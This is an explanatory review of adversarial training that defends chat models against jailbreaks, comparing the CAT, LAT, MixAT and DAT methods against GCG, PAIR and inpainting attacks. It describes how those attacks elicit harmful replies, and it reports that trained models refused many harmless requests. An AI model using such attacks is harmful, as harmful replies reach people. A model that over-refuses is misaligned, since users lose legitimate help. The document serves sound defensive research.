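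A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak, the counterpart of an adversarial example, is a prompt that gets a harmful reply anyway. The attack success rate here is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful reply.

### Why PGD cannot change text directly

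A pixel value can change by 1/255, but tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so a gradient step can't change one slightly. The model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Gradients can be computed with respect to embeddings, but a step along them usually produces numbers that don't match any token.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the usual gradient-based attack on text, is slow because it uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens and then tests many candidates. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, calculated that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG prompts, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to make one example. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), runs PGD on the embeddings and needs 20. Over a whole training run, CAT used about 700 times fewer passes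 than R2D2.

### One training step

Each harmful request x in the training data comes with a refusal and a harmful reply. The attack adds a change δ to the embeddings of the request and updates it ten times:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ ln p(harmful reply | x + δ))

Unlike the usual PGD attack on images, this one targets a particular output. The limit on the size of the change applies to each token separately. For Mistral-7B, the change to each token's embedding could have an ℓ2 length of at most 5% of the average embedding size.

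The weight update then lowers

loss = −ln p(refusal | x + δ) + ln p(harmful reply | x + δ) − ln p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

If the model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful reply 0.1, the first two terms add up to 1.61 − 2.30 = −0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.01, the sum falls to −4.38. Real replies have many tokens and far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. The third term keeps the model useful, since the model could otherwise lower the loss by refusing everything.

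The second term keeps falling without limit as the harmful reply's probability approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate, and that models trained until it was very low stopped answering harmless requests. They added a cut-off and used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

Their second method, CAPO, doesn't use the ordinary prompts. It takes the ratio of the probability of a refusal to that of a harmful reply, and compares it with the same ratio in the original model on the unattacked request. If h is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the ratio has grown, the loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, when the ratio has grown by a factor of about 7.4. Further growth raises the loss, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

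Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack to the activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) changed the activations at a single layer to raise the loss on a desired output. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead aimed the attack at specific harmful replies and applied it to four layers at once, with a separate ℓ2 limit on the change at each layer.

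### Gradients against replies

Most studies compare GCG with PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's replies. PAIR needs no access to the target's weights, gradients or scores. It resembles a label-only attack, although a written reply gives the attacker much more information than a class label.

Three later studies repeated CAT and ran both attacks. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) used 40 harmful requests, as Xhonneux and colleagues had. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) used 100. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) also used 100 and averaged over five attempts with each prompt. The table gives success rates before and after CAT.

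| Study | Model | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Dékány and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70% |
| Dékány and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 70% → 5% | 82.5% → 72.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 39% → 4% | 30% → 13% |
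| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 92% → 9% | 45% → 14% |
| Fu and Wang | Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% |
| Fu and Wang | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% |

CAT always made GCG, a white-box attack, much weaker. Its effect on PAIR, a black-box attack, ranged from none to a reduction of more than three quarters. In Fu and Wang's tests, GCG was still the stronger attack on four of six models after training, just as white-box attacks are usually stronger than black-box attacks on image models.

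Part of the disagreement must come from the attacks and the scoring. Before any training, PAIR succeeded on 82.5% of requests against Qwen2.5-14B in one study and on 45% against the same model in another. Results for R2D2 vary even more. Xhonneux and colleagues give PAIR's success rate against it as 60% in a table and 40% in the text, while Dékány and colleagues measured 7.5% on the released model. With 40 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is too small to explain such gaps.

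Fu and Wang's lower PAIR figures may also reflect damage to the models. A separate test measured how often a model's answers to ordinary questions beat those of a reference model. CAT lowered Mistral-7B's score from 91% to 16%, and a model that answers everything badly will also give fewer usable harmful replies. But Qwen2.5-7B still scored 77% after CAT, and PAIR's success against it fell by two thirds.

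Gradient masking may explain why GCG does so badly. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the embedding attack, it broke every model, so the gradients did lead to harmful replies. This is a useful basic check, but it shows little about how well gradients guide GCG's choice of tokens. They also found that CAPO with a single attack step cut GCG's success on Gemma-2B by 62.5 points, at least as much as CAPO with ten steps. Single-step training has often produced masking in image models, and a test with GCG alone would not reveal it.

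LAT has had fewer tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues did not try jailbreaks. They did test a classifier of violent text on adversarial examples that people had written by hand, and LAT's improvement over embedding-space training was only 1.1%, measured across the trade-off with clean performance. Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent and embedding attacks on Llama-3-8B:

| Training | GCG | PAIR |
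|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| Refusal training, no attacks | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 0.9% | 3.3% |

Refusal training alone stopped most GCG prompts but did not help against PAIR. Adding the attacks to training lowered the success rates of both. When Dékány and colleagues tested a released LAT version of Llama-3-8B, GCG never succeeded and PAIR succeeded on 20% of requests, down from 67.5% for the original model.

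### Adding text to the training examples

If the problem is that embedding changes do not cover rewording, training on reworded requests should help. Dékány and colleagues tested this with their method, MixAT, which uses a language model to paraphrase a harmful request persuasively and then runs the embedding attack on the paraphrase. They also trained on paraphrases alone. The table below shows their results for Llama-3-8B. Its last column counts a request if any of seven tests, including the plain request, produced a harmful reply.

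| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

These results are the best evidence that the range of attacks covered in training matters more than the attacker's access to the model. Training on embeddings stopped GCG, a white-box attack, but had no effect on PAIR, while training on paraphrases did the reverse. MixAT is weak against GCG, but adding GCG prompts to the training mostly removed that weakness. The ℓ∞-trained image networks that failed against rotations had likewise not been trained on them.

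Adversarial training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of 250 harmless requests that sound risky, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 98%, the CAT version with 48% and the MixAT version with 40%.

MixAT's coverage was also narrow. Hu and colleagues attacked models with "inpainting", in which a diffusion language model generates plausible prompts for a given harmful reply. Like a transfer attack, it creates prompts without using the target's gradients. It succeeded on 88% of requests against Llama-3-8B trained with CAT and 77% against the same model trained with MixAT using GCG prompts, while GCG succeeded on 4% in both cases. In contrast, examples from other models did less damage to PGD-trained image classifiers than white-box PGD did.

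Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), runs CAT on prompts from the diffusion model. Inpainting then succeeded on 32% of requests for Llama-3-8B and 14% for Qwen2.5-14B. This test favours DAT because the training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the attack, but PAIR's success also fell to 8% and 0%. When Llama-3-8B was trained on the generated prompts without embedding attacks, an attack that makes many random variations of a prompt succeeded on 88% of requests, so both parts of DAT were necessary.

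In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) changed the training loss to give more weight to the hardest examples in each batch. An example with loss L gets a weight proportional to e^(L/τ), so with τ = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get 12% and 88% of the weight. On a CAT-trained Mistral-7B, this lowered GCG's success rate from 32.5% to 17.5%. Fixed jailbreaks written by people succeeded on only 2.5% of requests even without the reweighting. The study did not include PAIR, and the low success rate of fixed prompts is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who adapts to each reply.

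Training with embedding attacks does not always help, either. *SecPO* (2026) reports trials on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. Training with six versions of the embedding attack left attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on a fixed set of text examples. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that LAT's training examples cover too few of the ways a model can comply with a harmful request.

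### Where the comparison with images breaks down

White-box attackers are still at least as strong as black-box ones, because an attacker who has the weights can also run PAIR or change the embeddings directly. PAIR leads GCG because GCG is a poor proxy for the best white-box attack.

On images, the defender trains on changes that the attacker can make, but a user of a chat service types text and cannot change embeddings or activations. Casper and colleagues say that they perturb the latent space to prepare the model for unforeseen failures, not to defend against an attacker with access to that space. Robustness to the training attack is therefore useful only if it extends to text. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models. Fu and Wang proved that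 allowing larger embedding perturbations in training lowers an upper bound on the error under attacks on the input. Their proof is for a simplified, linear model that solves regression problems, so it does not establish how much protection a chat model gets against rewording.

Text also has no agreed perturbation limit. An image classifier is meant to keep its prediction when the image changes slightly, but Hu and colleagues point out that safety for text has a different aim, since a harmful reply is a failure whatever prompt led to it. They set the embedding limit to infinity in training and restricted only the number of attack steps. Robust accuracy can't be estimated without a set of allowed changes. Even polite versions of harmful requests succeeded 15% of the time against a CAT-trained Mistral-7B and 12.5% of the time against R2D2, which had resisted every GCG prompt in the same study.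 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Carlini's argument that it is unclear how to check whether a model has become robust to text jailbreaks, because finding the prompts is such a hard search problem.

Success on images is also easy to score, since the predicted class is either right or wrong. For text, someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this makes robustness inseparable from the disputed question of what a model should do. In practice, another model makes the judgment. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared such judges with human votes on 596 replies. For every 100 replies that people considered harmful, a purpose-built classifier caught 97 but also flagged about 19 harmless ones.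 Three general chat models caught between 6 and 65 of every 100 harmful replies.

These errors can change which attack looks strongest. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), standard tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of the replies it collects. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, an attack that collects 100 of them has an 87% chance of being wrongly counted as successful. In one case in that study, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of their own results by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes their judge had counted were false. Attacks that try many prompts and read the replies benefit most from such mistakes, so part of PAIR's lead over GCG may come from the judge's errors.
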